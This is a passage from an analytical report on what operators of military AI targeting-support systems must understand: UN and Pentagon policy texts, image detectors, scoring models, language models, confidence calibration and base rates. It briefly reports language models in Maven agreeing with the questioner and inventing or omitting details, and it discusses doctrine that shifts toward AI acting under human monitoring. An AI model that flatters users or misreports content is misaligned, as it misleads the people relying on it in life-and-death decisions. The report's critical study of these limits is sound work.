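Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) sets out the wording on which the group had provisionally found consensus by 18 December 2025, subject to agreement on the whole text.

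Under the draft, states should ensure that the "capabilities and limitations" of these weapons, and their likely effects in different circumstances, are understood. They should do this through testing, including realistic simulations, and by giving operators and the chain of command "appropriate guidance, training and instructions". They should also provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

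States "must" ensure that individuals are accountable for the use of autonomous weapons, but they only "should" train people to understand them. An operator could therefore be held accountable for a system whose faults nobody explained to them. States also may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. This partly makes up for the weaker training requirement, because somebody has to be able to foresee what the weapon will do. As in Kwik and van Engers's argument, this is knowledge of how a system behaves in general.

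The draft covers only weapon systems that find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator", so it excludes decision-support software that produces a list for an analyst. A weapon still meets the definition if a person only sets its parameters in advance. The group left open the possibility of changing the definition later.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome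 as a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution the month before.

For now, the result changes little for operators of decision support systems. Even a binding protocol based on the December wording would not apply to them. Such a protocol might still have some influence, because an army that trains drone crews to understand a detector's limits would find it awkward to defend giving its analysts less training.

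### American changes in 2026

In April 2026, while the UN talks continued, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The public can read only the 2018 edition, which the Pentagon had already revised in September 2024. That edition sets out the steps from nomination to validation that the community centre went through earlier in this report. Outsiders know about the new text from a Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times carried as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

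The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting envisions a move from systems where a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may even require "completely autonomous systems". This would change what an operator has to understand. An operator who approves each target can ask for the reason before anything happens, but one who monitors has to notice that a case is unusual and then work out why, perhaps while the system is already acting. Monitors would therefore have more need to understand the system's shortcomings, so that they have some idea of what to look for.

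The doctrine also tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area and for compliance with the law. It says "unambiguous ethical guidelines" are needed for decisions made with AI, but does not provide them. The Straits Times mentions no requirement that anyone be able to explain a recommendation, though the doctrine may contain one, since most of its text is unpublished.

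The doctrine suggests that AI could quickly compare target data from several platforms to corroborate it. As the example of the weapon stores showed, agreement between two sources means little if they rely on the same data, so an operator would need to know what data both the comparison software and the detector use.

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. The deadline fell in early September, and no revised directive appears to have been published. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine that spring. Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the best available guide to the policy.

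The update is likely to have the same emphasis as the memorandum, which requires national security agencies to adopt AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines each quality. Controllability, for instance, is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A system could have all four qualities without giving its user any reason for a particular output, and the memorandum doesn't require AI to be explainable or traceable. It does order a training curriculum within 120 days, to keep relevant staff informed about AI's "capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security". The older texts also rely on courses to provide understanding.

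The memorandum also orders a separate policy, on the same 90-day schedule, to govern AI in national security systems generally. That policy could matter more than the directive for decision-support software, because it would apply whether or not the software counts as a weapon. A classified annex was also due, so some of the rules may never become public.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets the department set out in a 2021 memo, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system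 continuously once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had authority to hire ten people and had filled three posts by February.

The survey sampled only ten officials and did not measure what operators understand. Most of the officials' teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, the answers on monitoring are worrying for any approach that relies on training. If nobody tracks how a detector performs after the enemy changes its camouflage, instructors will keep teaching operators its old limitations.

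### Comparison with Singh's three parts

The texts differ most in whom they cover and in whether they reach decision support.

| Text | Who must understand | What they must understand | How the force ensures it | Decision support covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders | Functioning, capabilities and limitations | Testing, training, certification | Only as part of a weapon system |
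| US "traceable" principle | "Relevant personnel" | Technology, development and operational methods | Auditable data sources and documents | Yes |
| UK "understanding" principle | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and their outputs | Design, training, audit | Yes |
| NATO principle | Not specified | AI applications | Review, verification, validation | Yes |
| Political Declaration | People who use AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limitations | Training | Yes |
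| UN rolling text | Operators and the chain of command | Capabilities, limitations and likely effects | Testing, guidance, training | No |

Official policy agrees with Singh most on shortcomings. The directive, the British principle, the declaration and the UN draft all call for people to know a system's limitations, though none calls for operators to read code. The directive also calls for people to know how an adversary might exploit those limitations.

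The texts agree less about inputs. The American texts call for data sources that the right people can audit, which mostly concerns how developers built and documented the system. Singh wants the operator to know what the system is tracking. To judge a particular recommendation, the operator would also need to know which pictures or phone records went into it and how old they were.

The directive's word "functioning" probably covers a general account of decision logic, such as that the model scores people by their contacts and movements. Only the British principle extends to outputs, and it accepts an audit instead of an explanation. An operator who had completed every course in the table could therefore fail Singh's test on an individual target.

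Drafters have reasons to require only training. A principle that covers all of a ministry's AI, from combat to back-office work, has to be vague about how much understanding is enough. An army can certify training once and record it, whereas an explanation for each target takes time from staff who may have hundreds to review. Some models may also be unable to produce an accurate explanation. And if the law requires only grounds for trusting an output, as in the narrower version of Singh's claim, general knowledge of a system's record and limits might seem enough.

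Knowing a system's limits is enough only if the operator can tell whether one of them applies to the target on the screen. Suppose a course teaches that the software that flagged the community centre is unreliable when there is snow on the roofs. An analyst who took the course still needs to know whether the picture behind this flag was taken in January or June. A line in the target folder giving the picture's source and date would tell the analyst, and adding it would take the staff very little work, but none of the provisions quoted here specifically requires one.

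## Why reading the code is not required

Singh does not expect an operator to understand code, and none of the official texts requires it. With most of the software in question, even reading every line of code would not tell an operator why it had flagged the community centre.

### Written rules and learned weights

In older software, programmers write the decision rule themselves. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that many weapons already in service work this way. The automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, for instance, decide whether an object is a threat mainly by its speed and heading. A programmer could find that rule in the code, but the crew don't need to, because someone can tell them the rule in a sentence.

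A learned model has no line of code that defines what a target looks like. Its developers write code for a large formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights, and for a training procedure that changes the weights until the formula's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The same code can produce a tank detector or a cat detector, depending on the examples, and the difference between the two detectors is in their weights.

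A toy version of Christo's rating shows why this matters. Suppose the code contains only this formula:

rating = 1 + *a* × (calls to soldiers) + *b* × (journeys near a base)

If training sets *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 1, Christo's six calls and three journeys give him 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, and the system counts him as a member of the opposing army. If training sets them at 0.1 and 0.2, the same code gives him 2.2. An analyst who had read the code but not the weights could not tell how much the calls mattered.

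If a model had only two weights, the analyst could read them, and they would be a good explanation. An image detector may have millions. It applies them to the brightness of individual pixels, feeds the results into further calculations and repeats this many times, so no single weight represents trucks or crates. Nicholas Carroll, writing in 2026 for The Forge, an Australian defence website, notes that there is no line of code that reads "if X then do Y". Specialists can sometimes work out what a part of a network responds to, but the work is slow and the answers are usually partial.

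Some programs that use no machine learning are nearly as hard to read. Wood calls a system practically opaque if it has so many interacting functions that no person could feasibly follow them, even though each function is clear enough by itself. He contrasts this with opacity in principle, where nobody can fully trace how a system got from its training examples to its outputs. This distinction matters to an engineer but hardly matters to an analyst who has only three minutes to work.

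The software around the learned part still uses ordinary written rules. For example, somebody decided that a rating of 7 or above would count as membership, and a programmer wrote that into the software. The analyst should know this rule, since it means that Christo only just qualified, but can learn it from a line in the manual.

### A working account instead

The campaign group Article 36 asked for something very close to Singh's requirement five years before she did. In *Article 36 Podcast episode 5* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), recorded in March 2021, its managing director, Richard Moyes, said that users can't be expected to understand "every line of computer code" in a system. He gave the example of the online platform the speakers were using. None of them fully understood its internal workings, but they had a functional understanding of it. He wanted the user of a weapon to be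 able to give "a sufficient working account of how it functions", and above all to explain which external conditions would trigger it to apply force. His colleague Elizabeth Minor added that a commander must know what falls within the weapon's target profile (the description by which it recognises targets), including objects nobody intends to hit.

The comparison with an online call is slightly too reassuring, because people usually notice when a call fails. The picture freezes or the sound drops. With targeting software, a wrong rating of 7 looks exactly like a correct one. An operator's working understanding of the software therefore has to include failures that don't show on the screen, and the operator can only learn about those from someone else.

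Moyes also drew a parallel with European data protection law, which, he said, gives a person subject to an automated decision the right to a meaningful explanation after the decision is made. He wanted the user of a weapon to have an explanation beforehand, since the user must anticipate what the weapon will do. An operator of decision-support software can learn beforehand what triggers it and, once it flags something, can still ask about that flag before anyone attacks.

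The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had published a study of the same problem, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), in September 2020. Holland Michel distinguishes between predictability, which means that an AI system should do what people expect, and understandability, which means that it should do so for intelligible reasons. He also asks what level of each is appropriate "in any given instance of use", which suggests that a single standard for every system would be a mistake. Much of the dispute about the comprehension test is over whether understandability adds anything once a system is predictable.

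Wood quotes an example from Holland Michel about a drone that maps a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, the people who launch it can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that this is equally true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. He argues that predictability should be judged by whether people can predict what the drone will do in a given situation. On this view, functional understanding is largely a collection of conditional predictions, such as "if there is snow on the roofs, expect false flags".

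### Four levels of knowledge

The table separates four things a person might know about the software that flagged the community centre. The details in its middle column are invented.

| Level | What it would cover here | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | How the software fetches pictures, runs the model and applies cut-offs | Developers |
| Internal mechanism | Which patterns inside the network produce a flag | Developers, and investigators after an unexplained failure |
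| Functional understanding | The software reacts to new vehicle traffic and is unreliable in snow | Testers, weapon reviewers, operators and commanders |
| Grounds of one recommendation | Trucks appear outside this building in pictures from three dates in June | Operators, and the people who rely on their answer |

Testers produce most of the functional understanding that everyone else uses. Boothby, in his piece for the Lieber Institute, wants them to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system misperform, including hacking, corrupted software and misinterpretation of the task, and to test for all of them. Probably nobody can do that. UNIDIR (2021) warns in its summary of a report on data problems that autonomous systems may not perform in use as they did in testing, and will fail in ways that are "impossible to anticipate". Operators can therefore expect, at most, a list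 of the failures found so far.

Weapon reviewers and commanders need the testers' results more than the weights. In *Command Responsibility*, an article on autonomous weapons, the US Army lawyer Miller (2021) imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. A commander who knows this can confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. The commander can take these precautions without knowing why the weapon makes its mistakes. A commander whose staff use software to find buildings could likewise forbid them to rely on it in certain districts.

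Miller thinks somebody must be able to examine the system more closely after an accident. If investigators can't establish why it did something unforeseen, he expects commanders will have to restrict its use severely or stop using it. He also points out that a failure is unforeseeable only the first time. Investigators therefore need access to the internal mechanism, but they have time and specialist help, which an operator reviewing a target usually lacks.

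What operators need depends partly on what the software does. Kate Devitt, of the University of Queensland, describes several uses in a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm. If the software labels an object, a person may need to check the label. If it combines several sources into a theory about who is meeting in a building and why, the person should know the edge cases in which such combinations are unreliable. If it breaks a goal into steps and carries them out, a person would have to audit the steps to vouch for the result. These tasks are all demanding, but an operator could do any of them without reading the code.

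### Whether a good record is enough

Wood accepts that engineers need explanations to design and repair systems, but he doubts that explanations help the people who use those systems in combat much. An explanation short enough to read under pressure will probably leave out subtle factors that influenced the output, and one that includes them will take too long to read. He also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality and give an "explainable" system to people who have never trained with it.

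Wood would rather have operators who know their system as a handler knows a combat dog. The handler has no access to the dog's mind but can tell when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might understand dogs better in general but predict this one less well. Wood says he can recognise at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but that describing them would not help a stranger much, because the stranger has no baseline for comparison. He also cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. He attributes this to poor teamwork between the crew, their systems and other units, which he thinks an explainable system would not have addressed.

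Some medical ethicists make a similar argument: where causes are poorly understood, careful testing protects patients better than explanation does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. By contrast, a persuasive theory about why breast cancer returns led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. These ethicists also conclude that choosing a less accurate tool because it is easier to explain can lead to deaths. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

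This is a serious argument, but it is compatible with much of Singh's test. Wood says that a person who approves a weapon's engagements must understand its capabilities, its limitations and the context well enough to judge its reliability and stop it if necessary. The medical version of the argument would restrict each tool to the uses in which it has proved accurate, so doctors would have to know what those uses are. Both therefore require functional understanding, but they object to making an explanation of each output a condition of use. The disagreement is over whether an operator can do without that explanation if the system's record is good.

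The analogies don't carry over very well to targeting software. A handler works with the same dog for years and often sees quickly whether it was right, but Christo's analyst may never learn whether Christo belonged to the opposing army. A software update can also replace the model overnight, leaving the analyst with a different system under the same name. Medical trials can follow patients until the outcome is known, and diseases don't change their behaviour to deceive the trial, but an enemy who discovers that trucks attract attention can switch to cars. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to miss real targets rather than flag false ones. That assumption is reasonable for his argument, but an operator can't take it for granted.

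A deeper problem, which Boothby raised as a question, is that a system may give right answers in tests for the wrong reasons. Devitt gives an example from the covid pandemic. A model learned to predict serious illness from scans of patients who were either standing or lying down. Those lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to rely on the patient's position. It could have scored well on other scans taken in the same way.

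The same thing could happen with the software that looks for weapon stores. Suppose that 90 percent of the weapon stores in the test pictures had trucks outside, and only 5 percent of the other buildings did. A model that reacted only to trucks would have the same error rates as in the earlier example of a town with 1,000 buildings, 10 of which hold weapons. About 15 percent of its flags would be correct. Then an aid agency starts to distribute food, and trucks stand outside half of the harmless buildings. The model still flags 9 of the weapon stores, but it now also flags about 495 other buildings, and fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct.

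The software has not changed and the test results were accurate, so an operator who knows only the record has no particular reason to be suspicious when the aid convoys arrive. One who knows the software reacts to trucks would stop relying on it then.

Someone who thinks reliability is enough can rightly answer that the testers should have included aid convoys. But testers are much more likely to think of aid convoys if they know that trucks can trigger the system. Knowing what triggers a system helps people judge where its record still applies, which seems the best reason to want more than a record. Nobody has to read the network's weights to find out what triggers it. Testers could show the software the same buildings with and without trucks and report the result in one sentence.

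An operator also needs to know what the software's rating measures. In a well-known medical case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating accurately predicted deaths under normal treatment, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a doctor who used it to decide who could safely go home might have killed people. If the model that rated Christo learned from records of people the army had detained, his rating may measure how much he resembles those people rather than how likely he is to belong to the opposing force.

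With language models, even a track record is hard to establish. The Modern War Institute's *Laplace's Demon and the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* notes that reliability is difficult to gauge when the same input can produce different outputs. Staff who ask such a model to rank a list of targets might get a different order if they ask again, so one good ranking is weak evidence that the next will be good.

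None of this shows that every output needs its own explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the more modest argument that explanations that only approximate a model's reasoning can improve users' functional understanding and make doctors working with AI more accurate. Some military writers, including Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, put more weight on making the system's internal workings visible. Whether current methods can reveal the real cause of an output is a separate, technical question.

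### Accounts that explain nothing

The opposite worry is that functional understanding is too low a standard, because an operator might recite a description of the system that sounds informed but has no content. Moyes raised this problem himself. If developers have trained a weapon to recognise tanks but don't know which features it relies on, its user can say only that it will attack "things that look like tanks". Moyes did not think this was a meaningful explanation, and he suggested that such methods might be an unacceptable basis for a target profile. Image detectors are ordinarily built this way, so his standard is much stricter than his remark about computer code might suggest.

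Nothing the system does could contradict the description "things that look like tanks". If the detector flags an excavator, we could say the excavator looked like a tank, and if it misses a tank under camouflage netting, we could say the tank didn't look like one. Singh's vehicle example has the same weakness. Her shovel example doesn't, because it implies that the system will treat a man with a shovel and a man with a rifle alike, which could turn out to be false.

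An account should count only if it rules something out and somebody has checked that it holds. "It flags tracked vehicles with a turret, sometimes flags excavators, and misses tanks under netting" would qualify. Testers can check each part with photographs. If they found that the detector also flagged empty, muddy fields like those where its training tanks had stood, the account would be wrong, and the detector might be responding to the mud. This is the most important possibility to exclude, because a detector that responds to mud can be right about tanks for the wrong reasons. The account also has to use terms that an operator can compare with other evidence. A precise statement about pixel values might rule out a great deal without helping someone who is looking at a drone picture.

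How much an account must rule out depends on where the system is used. The confusion with excavators hardly matters in an empty desert, but beside a building site it may be the main thing the operator needs to know. A reasonable minimum is that the account covers the common innocent things in the area that could produce the same output. These would include aid trucks for the weapon stores and, for Christo's rating, people who regularly meet soldiers through their work, such as phone repairers.

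The operator must then apply the account to the target. For the community centre, a satisfactory answer might be that trucks appear in the pictures on three dates, no aid agency was delivering there, and there was no snow. The software in that story flagged twelve sites in a month, and an answer that would be the same for all twelve doesn't explain any of them.

Even a good answer of this kind may be wrong about what caused the flag. The trucks could be real, and the new roof could still have triggered the flag. But the answer gives reasons for relying on the flag that a colleague can check. If nobody can give such reasons, the staff should treat the flag like a tip from an informant they know nothing about and look for independent evidence.

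Accounts also go out of date. Moyes objected to weapons that develop or change their target profiles during use, because the user could not have described those profiles beforehand. Retraining the model in decision support software raises the same problem. It may fix the truck problem and introduce another, so the testers have to repeat their comparisons, and the operator has to know which version of the software the old warnings apply to.

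## Inputs, decision logic and known shortcomings of targeting AI

An operator can know more about the inputs, logic and shortcomings of some components of a targeting system than of others. Testers can check most of what matters about an image detector. A scoring model is harder to describe because much of its input comes from other software. An operator can often check a language model's output but can explain very little about why the model produced it.

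### Image detectors

A detector's output depends on the picture it is processing and on the labelled pictures its developers used to train it. An operator can know which sensor took the current picture, when, from what angle and in what weather. An operator reviewing a target can't look through the training pictures, but can learn which places, seasons, angles and types of vehicle they covered.

Project Maven had a lot of trouble getting its training images labelled consistently. If labellers disagreed about what counted as a truck, the detector was trained on inconsistent labels. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Katrina Manson said that the team started with volunteers from the armed services, who labelled the images inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on them. Commercial labellers did better, though not uniformly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which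 oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

A detector can also choose only from the labels its developers gave it. Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a white paper from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, imagine a submarine officer whose software classifies ships seen through the periscope. To show that this was realistic, they trained a classifier on the 20 most common classes in a database of fighting ships and gave it a photograph of a whaling ship. It gave 28 percent to "training ship", which they treat as more or less civilian, and 20 percent to "patrol boat". A heat map suggested that the harpoon on the bow had raised the military score and that the rigging had raised the civilian one. (Whether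 such generated explanations can be trusted is a separate question.)

The officer could learn from this that the training data apparently contained no whalers, and that a database of fighting ships is a poor source of examples of civilian vessels. The officer could also learn that equipment on the bow can raise the military score, so the system might make the same mistake with other working boats that have machinery at the front.

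The operator should also know the finest distinction the detector can make. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, notes that analysts often need to know only that something is a tank, while targeting staff may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, adds that these labels go out of date as an enemy modifies its equipment, and that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the pictures they need for retraining. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so even a correct label doesn't show whose tank it is.

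The cut-off is the most important part of the decision logic that an operator can state exactly. The detector flags an object only if its score exceeds this level, which somebody chose. With a lower cut-off, the detector finds more real targets but also produces more false flags, so an operator who sees twice as many flags as yesterday should ask whether anyone has changed it.

Manson's examples of shortcomings are mostly simple. Maven's detectors failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. At sea, a drop of spray on a boat's only camera could interfere with tracking. Enemies also cause errors deliberately. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a person can fool an image classifier by wearing a printed picture. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told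 Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage.

Camouflage makes a detector miss targets, while decoys and look-alikes cause it to flag objects that aren't targets. These false detections are the bigger problem for someone who reviews flags, because that person never sees the misses. Misses matter more to a commander who assumes that a district without flags is empty.

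A targeting system's sensor can't distinguish between some activities. In another scenario from Anneken and colleagues, an aircraft monitors the area around a military camp and its software detects a group of people. The software reports with high confidence that they are moving, but gives similar scores to "playing" and "running", and a slightly lower one to "digging". Ground cameras then show children playing. An operator who knows that the aircraft's sensor can't tell these activities apart would know to turn on the cameras before drawing any conclusion.

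### Scoring models

In the Airwars story, much of the evidence behind Christo's rating of 7 came from other programs. Software classified two of his social media posts as possibly endorsing the opposing army. Hacked street cameras tracked him near that army's base, and software that identifies people by face, gait or movement can mistake one person for another who takes a similar route. The telecoms records that tied the phone to him show who registered it, not necessarily who was carrying it.

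For each input, an operator can ask where it came from, how old it is and whether a person or a program produced it. Missing data is also worth asking about. Somebody who has no social media account and leaves their phone at home leaves the model little data, so a low score may mean only that the army knows very little about them.

Airwars says that such systems use decision trees, which check the data against a series of conditions, such as whether the person made more than five calls to soldiers. A person could follow one tree on paper, but a random forest combines the results of many trees and is much harder to follow. The operator can still know which kinds of evidence the model uses and what the cut-off is. If the software allows it, they can also remove the six calls and see whether the rating drops below 7.

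It is harder to see whether the model has counted one fact several times. The Modern War Institute cites this kind of problem as a reason to reject Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, for target analysis. The method tends to treat speed, altitude and heading as independent, although an aircraft changes all three together as it comes in to land.

The same error could be serious for Christo. Suppose the town has one member of the opposing army for every 100 other residents, and three clues (calls to soldiers, soldiers among online contacts and journeys near a base) are each four times as common among members. If the clues are independent, the model can multiply the three ratios (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). The odds that someone with all three clues is a member are then 64 to 100, or a 39 percent chance. But if the clues always occur together, because anyone who works with soldiers has all three,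 together they are no stronger evidence than one clue. The odds are then 4 to 100, or about a 4 percent chance.

A phone repairer would match all three clues, so the model could mistake one for a target. An operator who knows that the clues share an origin would look for something a repairer would not have, such as a uniform or a place in a unit.

Outdated records of both people and places are another weakness. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a report that American target databases were ageing and that a note identifying one site as a school was missed. A model that uses such a database will repeat its errors, and its score will not show that an entry is years old.

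### Language models

Language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find targets in pictures, as Manson explained in an interview with Jon Bateman (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). According to Air Force Times, Anthropic's model Claude ranks targets by strategic importance within the Maven Smart System and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, according to Manson's figures in GZERO Media (2026).

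An operator can know which documents the model received, how old they were and what question someone asked. Feldman and colleagues wanted military systems to reveal which training sources they had learned any particular behaviour from, but current language models generally can't do this reliably.

The decision logic is the hardest part to know. A language model predicts what text is likely to come next, and the Modern War Institute warns that it does so without real comprehension of doctrinal terms. Staff can tell it to rank targets by threat and distance, but they can't assume that it gave those factors the weight they intended. They can test this by reordering the list or rewording the question. If the ranking changes, the original was not a reliable guide to threat and distance.

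As Manson notes, these models tend to agree with the questioner. Staff who ask why a vehicle is a launcher are therefore likely to get reasons for thinking it is one. They would do better to ask what the vehicle might be.

The best-known shortcoming of language models is that they invent things. If a summary includes orders for a unit to fire, the operator can look for them in the original report. Omissions are harder to catch, because nothing in the summary shows that a note about a school was left out. The operator has to know that the model may drop such details, and check the original for protected sites even when none appear in the summary.

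ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that in an exercise called DASH-2, AI tools wrote ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, but ThreatBeat doesn't give the number. Without it, the difference in speed is hard to interpret, because someone has to find the bad plans.

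According to *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, people can in principle verify a classifier's identification of an enemy vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong, but generative systems that help with intelligence analysis and planning pose a different problem. This is probably partly because a ranking or a plan often has no single right answer to compare it with. An Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* favours narrow uses, in which people still have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like. By that standard, translating one message would be a more suitable use than ranking 300 targets.

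Staff can also have a model check its own answer, a safeguard that Manson mentions. This may catch some slips, but the same model does the checking, usually with the same documents, so an operator shouldn't count it as a second source.

### What a confidence score measures

Many image classifiers calculate confidence in two steps. The network gives each possible label a raw number, *z*, and a standard formula called softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 100 percent:

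confidence in a label = e^(*z* of that label) ÷ (sum of e^*z* over all labels)

Suppose the raw numbers for a vehicle are 2 for launcher, 1 for fuel tanker and 0 for bus. The formula gives launcher 67 percent. If the developers had trained the network slightly differently and the numbers had come out twice as large, at 4, 2 and 0, launcher would get 87 percent, even though the labels would be in the same order and there would be no new information about the vehicle.

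The formula also divides 100 percent among the labels on the list, so if the vehicle is a cement mixer and the list has no label for it, one of the wrong labels still gets the highest percentage.

An operator can read a score as a probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the objects it scores at 90 percent are labeled correctly. Testers check this by grouping results by score and counting how many labels in each group are correct. If only 60 of every 100 objects scored at 90 percent are labeled correctly, the operator should read "90" as 60, at least in conditions like those of the test.

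The US Air Force found a much larger gap in a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* picked up in December 2021, reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the test. The program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. On this second task, the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but, in Simpson's words, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

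The general's short account of this one test omits the number of images and doesn't define "right". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers can't tell which change caused the poor result. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator cited by Defense One, describes the general problem as too much training data from one vantage point and too little from others. Armed forces find this hard to fix because an enemy's missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians are.

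The test also weakens a reassurance in the white paper about the whaling ship. Anneken and colleagues credit their system with giving the unfamiliar ship low scores for several classes, which prompted a warning to the officer. Such warnings are desirable, and Feldman and colleagues had also asked for systems that indicate when their confidence is low. But the Air Force's program reported high confidence on unfamiliar pictures. Operators therefore have good reason to look again when a score is low, but little reason to skip that check just because it is high. An operator who knew that the program had learned from oblique views of single missiles could have distrusted its output on the overhead pictures whatever the score.

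Operators may get little help with this from their institutions. Pierson, who argues for much wider use of computer vision, writes that American intelligence and defence organisations have only limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty, and no clear doctrine for how errors carry through from one analytic product to the next.

### Published accuracy figures

The most widely quoted figures for Maven date from 2024. York (2024), citing Bloomberg in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven and 30 percent for Maven in snow. Air Force Times repeated the figures in 2026, but applied them to objects in general rather than tanks, and to bad weather or poor visibility rather than snow. It cites the same 2024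 report and has no new measurement.

Other accounts published in 2026 mostly describe earlier performance. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower when the military took detectors trained in deserts to the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, "detection scores" fell to between 10 and 30 percent, then began to recover after contractors retrained the models on satellite pictures of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels. It later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says, without giving a number, that accuracy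 is still not where anyone would want it.

The official account is more favourable. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance among Maven's achievements, again without figures. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) that the delay between an object appearing and Maven detecting it had fallen by 80 percent, a measure of speed rather than accuracy. The models may well have improved a lot since 2024, but no published figures seem to show it.

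NGA has also started a scheme to accredit image models for accuracy, reliability and security, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. The scheme's results would be very useful to operators if they included the conditions of each test. However, Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be.

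An operator could not judge how far to trust a flag even from a current figure of the same kind. "Identifies a tank 60 percent of the time" most naturally means that Maven finds 60 of every 100 tanks. The operator would also need to know how many lorries Maven labels as tanks. Kraus's figure for Somalia concerns the share of detections that were wrong, so it can't be compared directly with the 60 percent.

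### How many flags are right

Suppose an army is looking for missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. Its detector flags 90 percent of the launchers and 2 percent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so only 31 percent of its 288 flags are correct.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

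Here *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers (0.01), *d* is the share of launchers the detector finds (0.9) and *f* is the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags (0.02). The formula gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0198), which is 31 percent again.

A supplier could honestly advertise this detector as 98 percent accurate, since it classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.

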